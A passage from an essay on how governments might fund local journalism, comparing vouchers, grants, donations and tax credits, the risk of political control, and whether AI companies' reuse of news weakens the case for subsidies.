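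With a voucher, the government pays and the reader chooses the newspaper. France tried something close to this in 2009, when it offered people aged 18 to 24 a free copy of a daily newspaper of their choice once a week for a year. The state set aside about €5 million a year for some 200,000 subscriptions, or €25 each. The scheme reached young people who might never have bought a newspaper, but only for as long as the free copies lasted. In 2010 the American writers Robert McChesney and John Nichols proposed giving every adult a $200 annual voucher. Recipients could give it only to nonprofit outlets that made all their work free, so everyone could read the news that each voucher helped fund. The vouchers would cost more than $50 billion a year if every American adult used one.

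Direct grants can carry the same condition and cost less. Canada's Local Journalism Initiative began in 2019 with $50 million over five years to pay for reporting in places with little coverage, and other outlets can republish the stories for free. At $60,000 a reporter, $10 million a year would support about 165 people. They could cover many neglected councils, though they couldn't replace the newspapers that used to cover them.

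Donations can have the same effect as grants where there are enough donors. The Salt Lake Tribune raised $2.6 million to drop its paywall, but a newspaper in a poor county probably couldn't raise that much. People there lost the most when local papers began charging, so a government that wanted to help them would have to target its money at those counties.

### The danger of political control

A government that pays for news can threaten to stop. In July 2025 the US Congress cancelled $1.1 billion that it had already set aside for public broadcasting, after President Trump had accused NPR and the television network PBS of bias. Even without direct pressure, editors may be more careful in covering a government that is about to decide their budget for next year.

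Supporters of public funding reply that its design can limit this power. The BBC's charter lasts about a decade, so ministers can't cut its funding whenever it runs a story they dislike. They do gain a lot of influence as each charter runs out, and the current one ends in 2027. Canada let press and community media organisations, rather than ministers, choose who received its local journalism grants. Tax credits and vouchers leave the choice to readers, but somebody still has to decide which outlets qualify, and could exclude an unpopular newspaper.

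Private money brings pressure too. According to the Tow Center, Google and Facebook each promised $1 billion for news while governments were threatening to regulate them, and both later pulled back. Google also threatened to remove links to Californian news sites when the state considered making it pay. A newsroom with several sources of income is safer than one that depends on a single minister, platform or donor. Norway has many paying readers, which suggests that public money needn't drive out other funding.

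AI has created an objection to subsidies that earlier supporters didn't have to answer. Pearce, who supports public funding and has been working on a proposal for California, points out that money given to newsrooms also subsidises the AI companies that reuse their reporting for free. Taxpayers would be covering a loss that some of the world's richest companies helped cause.

That is a good reason to tax or charge AI companies, but a weaker reason to withhold the subsidy. A publicly funded newsroom has no subscribers to lose when chatbots repeat its reporting. If a chatbot accurately tells 10,000 residents what happened at the planning meeting, the grant does more good than it would have without the chatbot. The newsroom still needs credit, though, because residents who don't know which newsroom covered the meeting have little reason to object when the council or the government cuts its funding.
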